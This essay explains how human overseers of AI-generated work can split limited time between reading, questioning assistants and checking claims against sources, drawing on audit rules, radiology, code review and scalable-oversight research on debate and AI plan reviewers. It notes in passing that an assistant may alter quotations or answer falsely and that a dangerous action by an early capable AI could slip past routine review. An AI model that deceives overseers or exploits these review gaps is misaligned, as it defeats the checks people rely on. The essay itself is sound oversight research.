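# How overseers should divide limited time between reading, questioning and verifying

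## What do reading, questioning and verifying each give an overseer?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate activity by one or more people that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when their judgment, a set standard or the law requires it. The EU's AI Act makes such oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Part of the job is error detection, which means identifying inadequate output and deciding whether to override it.

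An overseer has to accept, reject or correct a piece of work, such as a research report, a table of extracted data or a change to a program. Most such work breaks down into claims, meaning statements or steps that are each true or false regardless of the rest. Overseers seldom have time to settle all of them. Foster argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) that a supervisor can follow one AI agent in detail but not hundreds, and so has to allocate scarce attention. Time is also short within a single long document. In *DeepFact*, a study of the long reports that AI research agents write, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note that one report may hold hundreds of claims and that a single hard claim can take hours to verify.

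Reading means examining the work without outside evidence. Questioning means asking an assistant for explanations, sources, weak points or objections. The assistant may be the system that did the work or a separate AI system. Verifying means testing one claim against evidence that does not depend on the system's own statements, for example by opening the cited source, rerunning the code or redoing the sum.

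A case from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an evaluation of AI-written investment reports, shows how the three differ. A system wrote that the UK competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the government's page on the case. Reading the sentence raises no suspicion, because it is specific and carries a link. Questioning an assistant might produce the right date or the same wrong one, and the overseer couldn't tell which from the answer alone. Checking the cited page reveals the error, because its timetable gives the closure date as 3 November. The evaluation found that 10–20% of claims in such reports were not adequately supported by their citations. An unsupported claim can still be true, however. Another system correctly described Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys but cited a web page that had never existed.

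### What each activity costs

Reading is quick and covers the whole work. It reveals contradictions, gaps, totals that do not add up and statements at odds with what the overseer already knows. Its weakness is that the system under review produced everything the overseer reads. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched twelve people use an agent that operates a web browser and keeps a written log of its steps. One participant, ordering food, read in the log that three items had gone into the cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. A quick look at the cart would have caught the error, so verifying is not always slow.

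Verifying usually takes longer than reading or questioning, though, and it covers one claim at a time. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert-hours to build a set of 944 verified claims, or roughly 25 minutes per claim across all rounds of work. Experts can also get checks wrong. Specialists with PhD-level training who worked alone on claims from their own fields correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they examined the verdicts and evidence of successively stronger AI verifiers. An AI assistant can therefore make verification more accurate, at least when it supplies evidence that an expert then judges.

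*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring the difference between consulting a source and consulting an AI explanation. In the study, 162 members of the public received answers that an AI system had extracted from three science articles, with errors planted in about 30% of the answers. Each participant had one kind of help: the full article, the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant, or an AI-written explanation of the answer.

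| Help available | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Three retrieved paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but an overseer cares most about the detection rate *d*, the probability of exposing an error that is there. With 30% of the answers wrong, the share of correct judgments minus the share of accepted answers equals 0.6*d* − 0.3. The averages in the table therefore imply that people caught about 74% of the errors with the full article, 81% with the retrieved paragraphs and 40% with the explanation. These rates are calculated from the published averages, but they agree with the direct finding of Irons and colleagues that the explanation group did significantly worse on wrong answers.

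The experiment tested a weak form of questioning. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, and participants could neither ask a follow-up question nor open the article. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants could easily consult the evidence documents. Explanations did not increase over-reliance compared with no explanation, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations probably do less harm when people can easily check the source.

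Some people do not distinguish questioning from verifying. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of information search with chatbots, participants with high trust in the chatbot either skipped fact-checking or used the same chatbot to do it. Others resent the effort of verifying. One respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI," which would be a fair objection if an overseer had to check everything.

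### The audit precedent

Financial auditors have long worked under the same constraint. They must give an opinion on accounts that someone else prepared, they cannot examine every transaction, and the people who know most about the accounts are the ones under examination. *AS 1105*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard on audit evidence, lists seven procedures, and each has a rough counterpart in the oversight of AI.

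| Audit procedure | What the auditor does | Counterpart in AI oversight | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Examines documents, records or assets | Going through the system's report, or opening a source | Reading for the report, verifying for the source |
| Observation | Watches others carry out a process | Following an agent's steps | Reading |
| Inquiry | Seeks information from knowledgeable people | Asking an assistant | Questioning |
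| Confirmation | Obtains a written reply directly from the confirming party | Writing to the body behind a cited fact | Verifying |
| Recalculation | Checks the arithmetic | Redoing a sum | Verifying |
| Reperformance | Independently repeats a procedure that company staff performed | Rerunning code or a search | Verifying |
| Analytical procedures | Studies plausible relationships among data | Asking whether a report's figures fit together | Reading |

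The PCAOB also ranks evidence by where it comes from. Evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. Under the PCAOB's rules, asking company personnel never provides enough evidence by itself to reduce audit risk to an acceptable level on a relevant point. More evidence of the same type also cannot make up for poor quality, so repeated reassurances from the finance department add little.

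Companies often give auditors electronic information that originally came from outside, such as a customer's purchase order. The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate whether this information is reliable, either by testing whether the company has altered it or by testing the company's controls over it. Similarly, an assistant could have altered a passage it quotes from a source, so the quotation becomes independent evidence only when the overseer finds it in the source.

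The analogy with auditing fails in one respect, because the people an auditor questions have a legal duty that an AI assistant does not. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) bars company officers and directors from coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor when they know, or should know, that doing so could make the financial statements materially misleading. The ban covers failed attempts and extends to people acting under the officers' or directors' direction, who may include customers or suppliers that send the auditor false confirmations. An assistant's developer or operator may have legal duties, but the assistant itself faces no penalty for a false answer. Since the PCAOB treats inquiry as insufficient even where the law forbids misleading the auditor, an overseer has at least as much reason to treat an assistant's answers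 as insufficient. The audit rule presupposes high stakes, however, and someone reviewing a list of restaurant suggestions can reasonably settle for less.

An overseer can ask an assistant the same question twenty times, reworded and in fresh sessions, with little effort, whereas a finance director would not sit through that. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the overseer knows where to look. Agreement is weaker evidence, because answers from one system can share a mistake. Bringing in a separate assistant helps only to the extent that it is competent and independent, the same two qualities that the PCAOB tells auditors to assess in a specialist whom the company employs or engages. A second assistant that sees only the original report has no new evidence about facts outside it.

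### Why the size of the budget matters

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge the actions of very capable AI systems. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) thinks the more central situation is one in which people could eventually understand any single action, but AI systems take too many actions for people to spend that long on each. Discussions of scalable oversight often start instead from actions that no human could understand. When time is the constraint, oversight techniques are valuable because they let people oversee AI systems better in the same amount of time.

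Shlegeris argues that a project has to oversee many actions, so it can spend only a tiny fraction of its whole budget on human labour for each one. That amount of labour determines how subtle a problem the overseers can resolve, so in practice they will miss some errors that they could have found with more time. He grants that the distinction disappears for arbitrarily subtle actions, where even the whole budget would not be enough. He expects these missed errors to matter most for early transformative systems that are not much smarter than people, because he finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would escape an investigation that used the entire project's resources, but very plausible that it would escape a routine review.

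A commenter on the post asked what it means to understand an action. A reply gave the example of an AI system that adds a feature to a codebase, runs tests and submits the change. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it does harm, such as opening a security hole, which may require studying parts of the codebase and the tests. Judging how good the proposed change is requires less than knowing the best possible solution, but it still takes longer when the flaw is subtler. The post presents an argument without measurements and calls for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources given to it.

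In a hypothetical case, an overseer has 60 minutes to review an assistant's report of 40 claims. Two claims are false, but the overseer does not know how many are. Reading a claim takes half a minute, asking the assistant a question about it takes two minutes, and checking it takes six. Reading the whole report would therefore take 20 minutes, asking one question about every claim would take 80, and checking every claim would take 240. The overseer has time to read the whole report but not to question or check every claim.

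The numbers in the example are assumptions, but not far-fetched ones. It allows six minutes per check. People in the experiment by Irons and colleagues spent 46 seconds checking a short answer with the article to hand, while checks in *DeepFact* took about 25 minutes per claim. The example also sets the prevalence of errors, meaning the share of claims that are wrong, at 5%. Huang and colleagues found that 27% of the ordinary claims in their test set were unsupported, but they had picked important and risky claims and counted inconclusive ones as unsupported.

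### Three aims for the same hour

How the overseer should divide the hour depends on the purpose of the oversight. One purpose is to find the errors in this particular report before somebody acts on it. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight real-time, and give the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on a specific patient. Here it makes sense to use reading and questioning to pick out the claims that look suspicious or would do the most harm if false, and then verify those.

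Estimating how often the system is wrong requires choosing claims differently. An overseer who checks the five most doubtful claims and finds two false cannot conclude that 40% of the report's claims are false. Under PCAOB rules, auditors may select specific items because they are suspicious or have a history of error, but they may not project the results to the whole population. Projecting results requires a representative sample, which in the simplest case means choosing claims at random.

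Overseers can still direct their effort when estimating, provided the statistical method allows for it. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) considers an organisation that has inexpensive AI predictions for many tasks but a limited number of human labels to correct them. Its method estimates how useful human labels are for each task as they come in, and assigns later labels accordingly. It matched the estimation error of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another.

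When oversight provides feedback for training, the system learns from the overseer's verdicts, which become labels such as rewards or preferences between two proposed actions. An overseer who only reads will tend to reward work that reads well, whether or not it is true. Checking gives better labels but fewer of them. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, developers may do best to produce far fewer and much more expensive labels than they have been used to, though he says this needs study. Delay also usually matters more in training than in estimation, because when a system learns while it works, late labels are less useful, however careful they are.

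## What does reading catch, and what does it miss?

Researchers who track radiologists' eye movements divide missed abnormalities into search errors, where the reader never looked at the spot; recognition errors, where the reader looked too briefly to notice anything; and decision errors, where the reader looked long enough but dismissed what was there. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Search errors seem to matter more in mammography. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24–36% of missed targets in mammography come from failing to search the right area, and that radiologists inspect only about half of an image before deciding it shows no lesion.

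An overseer reading a report can fail in the same ways, and extra reading time helps with some more than others. It lets an overseer who stopped at page 10 reach page 30, but doesn't help one who has already read and believed the wrong closure date for the Amazon investigation. Eye-tracking studies usually separate recognition errors from decision errors by a single cut-off in looking time. Adamo and colleagues think this may misclassify some misses, because different abnormalities take different times to recognise.

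### Where people look, and how fast they read

Code review is closer to AI oversight than reading X-rays is. Tools such as GitHub list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change spanning five Java files. They had planted one bug in the first file and one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

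One bug was in a function that failed to give a discount to customers at membership level 2. When its file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers found the bug (61%). When its file came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The other bug was a missing "break" statement that gave British customers the wrong shipping cost. 26 of 50 reviewers found it when its file came first (52%) and 24 of 56 when it came last (43%), a difference small enough to be chance. Reviewers had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Yet more than 70% of them thought the file's position had made no difference to whether they found either bug.

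The effect looks much smaller in ordinary projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a project's code. Of the files in first position, 56.7% were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. Position may not have caused even that gap, because alphabetical order puts different kinds of file in different places. Files that reviewers commented on were no less likely to need a later fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on troublesome files. An overseer can guard against order effects with almost no extra effort by starting a second reading from a different place.

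Reading speed has a larger effect. Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) collects measurements from code inspections, including a 1993 set from Basili and Perricone and a 1991 set from Russell. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Measurements | Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basili and Perricone | 50 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
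| Basili and Perricone | 150 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Basili and Perricone | 200 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Russell | 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Russell | 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Russell | 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors in Russell's data who read five times as fast found 78% fewer errors in the same amount of code. But they covered five times as much code, so they found about as many errors per hour. An overseer with one hour and too much material to read carefully may therefore lose little by reading fast, at least if all errors matter equally. Slow reading is better when the overseer can cover everything and must miss few errors. Teams may have slowed down over code that looked bad, in which case part of the 78% drop is due to the code rather than the speed.

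In two other comparisons, slower reviews found more, though neither comparison isolates the effect of speed. In one organisation in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers reviewing their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects present, while peer inspections at just over 200 lines an hour found 68%. The inspectors also had the advantage of looking at somebody else's work. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviews that took longer were more likely to have caught the defect.

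*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people read code more carefully when they believe an AI system wrote it. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reviewing four Python files. People had written all of the code, but some segments were labelled as the output of a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% where it was more complex. The length of their eye jumps, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the study did not measure whether participants found them, so it does not show whether the extra time helped.

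### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed about 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and about 30% when one bag in a hundred did. The effect is separate from any decline in attention over a long session.

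Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases had cancer, including the added ones. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six in that session, and seven were found by all six.

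The hospital and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the six radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues reply that this should have made the radiologists less careful there, yet they did better. False alarms also rose from 20% of healthy cases in the hospital to 27% in the laboratory, as the prevalence effect predicts, though the difference was not significant.

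A particular kind of error can be rare even where errors in general are common, and readers may miss it for that reason. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, an overseer who often finds wrong dates in a system's reports may stay alert to dates and still overlook the one invented experiment.

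Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Evans and colleagues argue that people who seldom see a target demand more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects the claim about stopping sooner for moving displays. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. Some misses may just be hasty keypresses, since Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found far fewer misses when people could take back their last response.

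Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have mostly disappointed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

These experiments used pictures, so applying them to text is an extrapolation, but overseers will probably get worse at spotting errors as AI systems make fewer of them. Fewer errors would still get through in total, but the improvement would be smaller than the systems' error rates suggest. At the miss rates Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found, people screening 1,000 bags would miss 35 targets if half the bags held one, and three if one in a hundred did. The number of missed targets falls by a factor of about 12, while the number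 of targets falls by a factor of 50.

### When one error hides another

Radiologists who have found one abnormality in an image are more likely to miss the next. They have called this "satisfaction of search" since the 1960s, when the usual explanation was that the reader felt satisfied and stopped looking. It can account for up to a third of the mistakes in some kinds of radiological reading, according to Adamo and colleagues.

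Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, built a test that resembles searching an X-ray but needs no training. Participants searched photographs of dense forest for semi-transparent faces, some easy to see and some faint. The researchers made several versions of each photograph that differed only in which faces it contained, and allowed an average of 30 seconds per photograph.

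| Participants | Missed a faint face on its own | Missed the same face beside an easy one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 lay people | 42% | 52% |
| 18 radiologists | 31% | 50% |

Early stopping explains a good part of this. When the lay participants missed the faint face, they had searched for 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one and 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing. Those who searched longer after finding a face also caught more of the faint ones. But the time limit may have encouraged people to stop. And in an earlier study, radiologists missed second abnormalities even though they spent just as long on images with two as on images with one.

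Other explanations are that the first find leads people to look for more of the same, or that it takes up attention and memory. Experiments support the second idea, because people missed fewer of the other targets when the first one vanished after they found it. Adamo and colleagues conclude that none of these theories explains all the results.

Fregnan and colleagues found no such effect in code. Of the 52 reviewers who found the discount bug, 26 also found the shipping bug, as did 24 of the 54 who missed the discount bug. But skilled reviewers are more likely to find both bugs, which could mask a modest tendency for reviewers who find one bug to miss the other.

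Stopping at the first error makes sense if one error is enough to reject the work. An overseer who has to correct the work should fix or strike out each error and continue from there, which is the closest equivalent to making the target disappear. The evidence that checklists help is poor. *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities* mentions an earlier study that found no benefit, possibly because radiologists had to look away from the image to use the list.

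### When to leave the page

The people in the earlier studies had only the material in front of them, but those in Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017) could also search the web. Wineburg and McGrew watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students mostly stayed on the site, and official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the site and then opened new browser tabs to find out what others said about the organisation behind it, which Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. The fact-checkers reached better-founded conclusions than the other two groups, in a fraction of the time.

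An overseer can copy the habit only in part. The participants had to judge a whole website, and an organisation's reputation is a guide to most of what it publishes. An AI system also has a track record, but it states true and false claims in the same confident style, so an overseer who knows it is right 95% of the time still cannot tell which claims are wrong. Leaving the page early is right when a claim depends on outside facts, matters to the conclusion and is quick to look up. It is also right when the whole work rests on one source, because studying a report's reasoning is of little use if its main source does not exist.

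An overseer who turns to outside sources before finishing the text can miss internal contradictions, because a reader has to see both conflicting claims to notice the conflict. Suppose the overseer in the 40-claim example reads a random half of the claims first. The chance of having read any particular false claim is 50%, but the chance of having read both claims in a contradictory pair is 20/40 × 19/39, or about 24%. Contradictions are worth finding because they prove, without outside evidence, that something is wrong. Reading all 40 claims takes 20 of the 60 minutes, so in most cases the overseer should finish reading before turning to outside sources.

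### What is not on the page

Omissions are hard to find by reading because a reader can only doubt what is on the page. An investment report that leaves out a lawsuit reads just as smoothly as a report on a company that nobody has sued. Checking each claim in the report will not reveal the lawsuit either, since every claim may be true. However, an overseer who opens a source for another reason may come across it.

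Both bugs that Fregnan and colleagues planted were omissions, and about half of the reviewers found each one. But the reviewers could check the discount function against a comment above it that listed which customers should get which discount. In the shipping code, they could compare the British case with the cases for the other countries, which all had the "break" statement it lacked. Readers of research reports seldom have a list of what the report should contain.

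AI reviewers appear to have the same difficulty. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), AI systems that reviewed work in a fresh session caught 48% of planted factual errors but only 19% of errors labelled "MISS", which presumably covers missing content. Having the AI review the work twice in one session did not help; it caught 40% and 14% respectively.

It helps to compare the work with a standard, ideally one that the overseer writes before reading, because a well-organised report can make its own selection of topics look complete. The standard can be as simple as the instructions given to the AI system. Of the 32 reviewers whom Khojah and colleagues studied, 14 used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either as background or as a requirement for the code. Auditors looking for unrecorded debts similarly start with outside documents, such as suppliers' invoices, and look for them in the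 accounts.

### How much to review at once

An overseer can approve an AI agent's work action by action or as a whole plan, and the choice affects both how many errors get through and how much sound work the overseer rejects. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured both effects using AI reviewers instead of people. They took correct plans for agents that handle retail orders or operate several apps, and made a bad copy of each by changing one action to a wrong one that the software would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The reviewers judged the good and bad versions separately, seeing one, two, three, five or eight actions that ended with the original action or its replacement.

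The results for two of the six models on the retail tasks were as follows.

| Actions reviewed at once | Llama 3.3 70B: bad plans rejected | Llama 3.3 70B: good plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: bad plans rejected | Claude Opus 4.8: good plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 98.5% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 100% | 19.4% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 100% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 100% | 74.2% |
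| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |

The models rejected more bad plans when they reviewed longer stretches of actions, but they were rejecting nearly all the good plans too. Han and colleagues therefore score a reviewer by the share of bad plans rejected minus the share of good plans rejected, so a reviewer who rejects everything or guesses at random scores zero. All six models scored best when they reviewed one or two actions at a time, on both kinds of task.

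Long stretches were hard to review partly because their actions had not yet run. The reviewer could not see the results, and a later action often depends on what an earlier one returned. When the researchers restored the missing results, Llama's score at eight actions rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Its best score was 0.602, with two actions. A reviewer asked to approve a long plan in advance might therefore do better to approve the first steps, see what they return and then review the rest.

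People seem to miss more errors when they review larger units. Panko cites inspectors who reported finding 72% more errors when the pieces of code were smaller. Rahman and colleagues found that the odds of any given file receiving a comment fell by about 8.7% with each extra file in a pull request. In the Chromium OS project, reviewers were less likely to catch security defects in changes that spread across more directories.

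Very small units also have a drawback, since a reviewer may approve each of ten steps without noticing that together they do the wrong thing. Rahman and colleagues found that pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. They suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context, though developers may also make many small changes to code that was already troublesome. A reasonable compromise is to review in small pieces and then reread the whole to check how they fit together.

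### Measuring one's own miss rate

Overseers can estimate how many errors they missed by having a colleague plant known errors. If an overseer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is about 70%. If the overseer also finds seven real errors in the same reading, there were probably about ten in all (7 ÷ 0.7), so about three remain. With only 20 planted errors, this estimate is rough. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, which would put the total number of real errors between 8 and 15.

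The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Evans and colleagues planted some mammograms that an earlier reader had passed as normal, so the set was not a typical sample of cancers, and the 30% miss rate may differ from the radiologists' usual rate.

Planted errors should also be few. Falsifying ten true claims in a 40-claim report that already has two false ones would raise the share of false claims from 5% to 30%, and the overseer would probably become more alert than usual. Spreading the planted errors over many reports avoids this. Somebody must keep a record of them and remove them before anyone uses the work. Evans and colleagues gave their planted cases fictitious names and blocked them from official interpretation.

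Planting might also keep readers alert, a use that *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explores. But a second reader may help at least as much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people screen each image.

A second reader also makes it possible to estimate the remaining errors without planting any. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers mark a batch of animals, release them and see how many turn up in the next catch. Suppose that two people read the same report separately, and one finds 12 errors and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second reader found 6 of the first reader's 12, which suggests a detection rate of one half. If 10 errors are half of the total, there are 20. In general,

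total errors ≈ (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both.

Between them, the readers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain. With numbers this small, chance affects the estimate a lot. If the readers had found five errors in common, the estimated total would have been 24, and if they had found seven, it would have been 17. The readers must also confirm that each error is real, because false alarms that only one of them raises inflate the estimate.

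The formula assumes independence, meaning that the second reader is as likely to find an error the first found as one the first missed. If readers compare notes, or use the same assistant to point out weak spots, their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If they divide the report between them, or have different specialities, their findings overlap too little and the estimate is too high.

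Independence also fails when some errors are much easier to find than others, even if the readers never speak. Suppose a report has 10 obvious errors, which each reader finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each reader will find about 11 errors, and both will find about 8 of the same ones. The formula estimates a total of about 15, half the true number. The extreme case is an error that reading cannot reveal at all. Two careful readers could find exactly the same errors, both accept the wrong date for the Amazon case, and calculate that nothing was left to find.

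## When does questioning the assistant help?

Questioning an assistant can make the next check more useful. For example, two readers who have both accepted a wrong date can still ask the assistant where it came from. The answer alone does not settle whether the date is right, just as inquiry alone does not settle a point in an audit. But overseers can use questions to identify the claims a conclusion depends on, draw out a statement specific enough to check, or find where two assistants disagree.

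Many claims in a report could be false without changing what anyone does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises independently checking the claims whose failure would change the decision, which for a research report means opening the primary source behind each one. An assistant can list these claims quickly, and the overseer can test part of the list by reading. If the conclusion still follows without a claim, that claim did not need to be on the list. Claims the assistant left off are harder to notice, so it helps for the overseer to write a short list before seeing the assistant's.

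Other claims are too vague to check. If the investment report had said only that British regulators no longer had concerns about Amazon, the overseer would not have known what to look up. If the overseer had then asked which investigation had closed and when, the assistant might have given the wrong date. Even that answer would have been useful, because the overseer could have refuted it with a single source.

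### Halving a dispute

When two assistants disagree about a long argument, an overseer can use the disagreement to find the one step that needs checking. Suppose a system values a company in 64 steps, each using the result of the one before. One assistant accepts the final figure and another rejects it, though both accept the starting data. The overseer asks each assistant for the result after step 32. If the results match, the assistants diverge in steps 33 to 64; if not, they diverge in steps 1 to 32. The overseer then asks about the middle of the remaining stretch, and repeats this until one step is left. The table shows a case in which the assistants diverge at step 41.

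| Round | Overseer asks for the result after | Do the assistants agree? | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 32 | Yes | 33–64 |
| 2 | Step 48 | No | 33–48 |
| 3 | Step 40 | Yes | 41–48 |
| 4 | Step 44 | No | 41–44 |
| 5 | Step 42 | No | 41–42 |
| 6 | Step 41 | No | 41 |

The assistants agree on the result of step 40 and disagree on the result of step 41, so the overseer needs to check only step 41. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so 64 steps take six rounds and 1,000 take ten. If each question to each assistant takes two minutes and each check takes six, as assumed for the 40-claim report, the whole procedure takes 30 minutes for 64 steps, compared with 384 minutes to check every step.

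Halving an argument works only if it divides into steps whose results both assistants can state. Calculations, proofs and program runs usually do. The claims in a research report mostly do not build on each other, so halving does not suit them. It is simpler for the overseer to have both assistants mark every claim true or false, and then to check the claims on which they differ.

At least one assistant must also be honest and competent throughout. Suppose both make the same mistake at step 10 and then diverge at step 41. The search will lead the overseer to step 41, and even if the overseer rules correctly on it, the winner's final figure will still be wrong. An honest assistant might also recognize that a conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes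 a protocol for such cases that also repeatedly splits an argument into steps.

The overseer must then be able to judge the last step correctly, because the whole verdict depends on it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for human mistakes by basing its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. These rates can be high. Judges as fallible as the specialists who worked alone in *DeepFact* would often pick the wrong winner, even after halving had isolated the right step.

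Halving is closely related to debate, an oversight method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calls a debate doubly efficient when the honest debater needs little more effort than solving the problem would take, and the judge needs far less. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a judge can verify any computation of feasible length with a number of human judgments that doesn't grow with that length. In the simplest case, the judge needs time proportional to at most *S* × log *T* for a computation with *T* steps and *S* units of memory. The number of rounds in halving also grows with log *T*.

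Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a contract that is too long for experts to read in full, where a misplaced comma could cost millions. The AI debaters would need to show a human rater only a few sentences, however long the contract was. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in a form that careful people could judge in full if they had enough time.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines a version of debate with cross-examination. One system makes a series of claims, the other stops the debate when it disputes one, and the judge settles only that claim. An overseer can copy this by asking a second assistant for the first step it rejects. This takes one question instead of six rounds, but it requires the second assistant to check the whole argument and not miss the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort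 as the minimum number of bits of the debate transcript they have to inspect, and argues that this number can stay small even for complex problems. These are mathematical results about idealised debaters and judges, and people have done less well in experiments.

### Questioning a single model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reports an early test of whether people can get reliable answers from an unreliable model by questioning it. The test used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU is mostly exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the full story. The model had access to the story. Participants could ask the model anything and restart the conversation whenever they wanted.

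| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People questioning the model | 75% | 77% |

Participants found several kinds of question useful. They asked for specific facts and definitions before asking the main question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They turned each answer option into a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, which exposed inconsistencies. With the stories, they asked for a quotation or searched the text for a distinctive term from the model's answer, such as "radium gun". Searching the text was a form of verifying, because the story could prove the model wrong.

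The results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues left out two of the original ten because they did so well alone (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) that they probably already had the knowledge or skills the model was supposed to provide. Even when the participants' combined vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was wrong 19% of the time.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and found that longer questioning was associated with worse answers on MMLU. Participants averaged 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly, and each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. There was no such link on QuALITY, where participants averaged 4.5 messages for both right and wrong answers,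 according to an extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025).

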